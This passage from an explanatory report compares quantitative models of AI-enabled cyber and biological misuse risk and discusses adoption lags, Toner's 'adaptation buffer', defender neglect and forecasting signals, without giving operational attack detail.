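Several published models of AI misuse multiply factors similar to those in the main formula, but they differ on whether AI changes how many people attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) links test scores to the risk of cyberattacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how an AI company could argue that its safeguards keep risk low.

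| Model | Kind of attack | How willingness enters | Whether AI changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* | Cyberattacks on large corporations | Number of attackers and of attempts | Not estimated |
| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | Novices trying to make a dangerous pathogen | Fixed number of attempts per year | No |
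| Righetti | One to five people trying to start an epidemic | Share of capable people who try each year | Yes, doubles for people without a PhD in laboratory biology |
| Murray and colleagues | Nine types of cyberattack | Number of attackers and of attempts | Yes, estimated for each type |
| Anterola and colleagues | Several types of cyberattack | Number of attempts per year | Yes, by illustrative amounts |

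Holding the number of attempts fixed simplifies a model, and it suits a company that wants to know how much its safeguards slow down a given attacker. But the model will underestimate the risk if easier attacks attract more people.

In the main scenario of Righetti's model, AI enables an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The annual chance that an individual or tiny group causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. Part of the rise comes from Righetti's assumption that people without a PhD in laboratory biology would be twice as likely to try if AI made success more likely. Multiplying the model's central values gives about 1.1 percent with that assumption and 0.7 percent without it, so the greater willingness to try accounts for a little under half of the increase.

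Righetti also varied the factors separately and then together. Raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000.

These results depend heavily on judgement. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, were close to Righetti's. But they had read Righetti's estimates first, which may have influenced theirs. Judging by the mid-2025 laboratory trial, the AI models of that time fell well short of the scenario, though newer ones may have come closer.

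Murray and colleagues let AI change all four of their factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. The AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine types of attack. No factor was consistently the most important, and attempts per attacker was never the main driver. AI could therefore raise the harm from cybercrime even if each criminal attacked no more often than before.

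Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine types, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the rest, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate experts. Where they could compare the two, the humans expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. For two of the types, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' figures implied that AI reduced expected harm. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the language model gave narrow ranges.

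Their method also works poorly for new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never attacked a certain type of industrial plant, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. Forecasters have to estimate the number of such attacks directly.

Anterola and colleagues add a factor for how a company releases its model. They set it to 1 for a model the public can use through the company's servers, below 1 for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. They call their values illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological attacks.

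Uncertainty about the starting figures can matter more than the lag. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures measure different things, and confusing them would cause a larger error than ignoring a lag of several years.

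Neither Righetti nor Murray and colleagues include a separate factor for the adoption lag. In their AI scenarios, attackers have already caught up with the technology, so a forecast for next year should usually be lower.

### The few attackers who matter most

A forecast for the average attacker can badly understate the most severe risks, because a few people may be both more able and more willing than everyone else. In Righetti's estimates for a world without advanced AI, about 150,000 people have both a PhD in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack. They make up less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 220 million people in the model but account for about 70 percent of the attack risk. Multiplying everyone's average ability by their average willingness would give less than a fifth of the model's total risk. It is safer to apply the formula to each group separately and add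 the results.

The typical adoption lag is also a poor guide when one adopter is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose 20 unusual groups would use a new weapon to kill as many people as possible, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of adopting it. About half the groups would still not have adopted it after 13 years, but the chance that at least one adopts it in the first year is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent.

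Terrorists are usually reluctant to start an epidemic, because it could kill their own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State, for example, directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Righetti mentions doomsday cults and people who think humanity should die out as possible exceptions.

The damage varies as much as the attackers do. According to Righetti, most estimates of the average death toll of a major epidemic fall between 1 and 4.5 million, but they drop to between 0.4 and 1.1 million when they exclude epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from epidemics so large that one may never happen in a forecaster's lifetime.

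An average can hide this, so Murray and colleagues suggest also giving the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Laws in California and New York provide one possible cut-off. According to Anterola and colleagues, these laws define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

### The lag as time for defence

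Defenders can use a delay to make later attacks less harmful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between the most advanced models gaining a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. During the buffer, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

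Toner proposes this as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI out of attackers' hands indefinitely. The best models cost more and more to train, but matching a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Something that first required a world-class computing centre may run on a good laptop a couple of years later. Controls would therefore have to cover more and more people and machines, becoming more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

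The buffer ends and the adoption lag begins when attackers can get the capability, so defenders have both periods to prepare. The buffer is more dependable because AI companies can lengthen it by keeping a model private. Nobody controls the adoption lag, and a free tool can end it without warning.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying the wide release of dangerous capabilities, and recognising earlier that they are coming. Defenders could use the extra time to help power and water companies improve their security against hacking, and to work on vaccines, protective equipment and better outbreak detection against biological attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. In the main formula, such measures mostly lower the share of attacks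 that succeed, or the damage each one does. If defenders used three extra years to halve attackers' success rate, successful attacks in the earlier S-curve example would level off at 50 a year instead of 100.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. AI may advance so quickly that several threats arrive at once, or someone may find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. Preparing too early can also do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

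A harder problem is that many defenders don't use the time they have. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had trained staff in security in the past year. Companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack.

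Murphy and Stone think this neglect has often been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and expensive and so left many vulnerable companies alone. The lag can weaken defences, because each quiet year seems to confirm that security isn't worth paying for. If AI then replaces the scarce labour, attackers will find plenty of easy targets. The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, which mostly exploited poor basic security, support this argument. A forecaster should therefore lower the ceiling only for defences that organisations have put in place, not just because they had time to prepare.

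Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their models because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for badly run companies but less convincing for large technology firms, which began using AI to find flaws in their own software while most criminals on forums were still getting little benefit from it.

### Signs that should move a forecast

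Each sign below is evidence about one or more factors in the formula, so a forecaster can change those factors and leave the others unchanged.

| Sign | Factor | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A free or cheap AI attack tool that beginners can run | Choice and success | Up, possibly within weeks |
| A well-known attack in which AI clearly beat the familiar method | Consideration and choice | Up, especially if others can easily copy it |
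| A security measure that blocks the familiar method when an AI-based one is available | Choice | Up |
| An open-weight model that matches a dangerous capability of the leading private models | Choice and success | Up, because the buffer has ended |
| A controlled trial in which AI helps beginners complete a whole task | Success | Up |
| A sharp fall in the cost of each attempt | Choice and attempts per attacker | Up, most of all for victims who were not worth attacking before |
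| Stricter checks on buyers of a material the attack requires | Success | Down |
| Organisations installing security updates faster | Success | Down |
| Criminals complaining that each victim brings in less money | Choice | Down, because the market may be full |
| Police closing a service that attackers rent | Choice and success | Down for weeks or months, but hardly at all if attackers can keep their own copies |

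A forecaster should weigh a sign by how much more likely it is to appear if criminals are about to adopt an AI method widely than if they aren't. Suppose the forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of wide adoption within a year, which is odds of one to four. A sign that is four times as likely to appear if that adoption is coming would make the odds even, or 50 percent. A higher score on a hacking test is weaker evidence about timing, because scores have been rising whether or not criminals were adopting AI.

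Signs that share a cause should count only once. In November 2026 the FBI's warning about ARTEX, the news coverage and the rush to copy the code all concerned the same tool. Treating them as three independent signs, each four times as likely before a take-off as at other times, would have raised a 20 percent estimate to 94 percent.
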